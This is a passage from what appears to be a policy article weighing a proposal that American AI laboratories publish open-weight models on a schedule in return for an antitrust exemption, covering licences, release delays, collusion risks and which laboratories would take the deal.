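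The schedule is meant to make American releases predictable. They are currently voluntary and irregular, so a company that builds on one can't plan around the next. Chinese models also tend to have more permissive licences. Among published models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese ones carry one of two permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones. If the scheduled releases had licences that let any host sell access, competition should bring the price of access close to the cost of computing.

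A delay before each release would work like Nordhaus's limited patent, giving the laboratory time to recover its costs. But the delay would have to be short for the model to stay competitive. If the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four months, an American model published six months after its launch would be about two months behind its Chinese rivals. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that releases must be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, and that the range meeting all three conditions is narrow.

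The exemption could also harm consumers, because laboratories that share information about attacks might go on to share plans about prices or release dates. If they agreed to delay a model, outsiders might struggle to tell whether it was a dangerous one, whose delay might benefit society, or a cheap one, whose delay would hurt users. A regulator could limit the exemption to named kinds of security information and keep a record of every meeting.

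The trade's appeal depends on how much the laboratories want the antitrust exemption. A company with a large lead gives up the most by publishing, so it might prefer to forgo the exemption and face the antitrust risk. The laboratories most likely to accept would then be those that already had reasons to publish, and the policy would add fewer published models than its schedule would lead one to expect.
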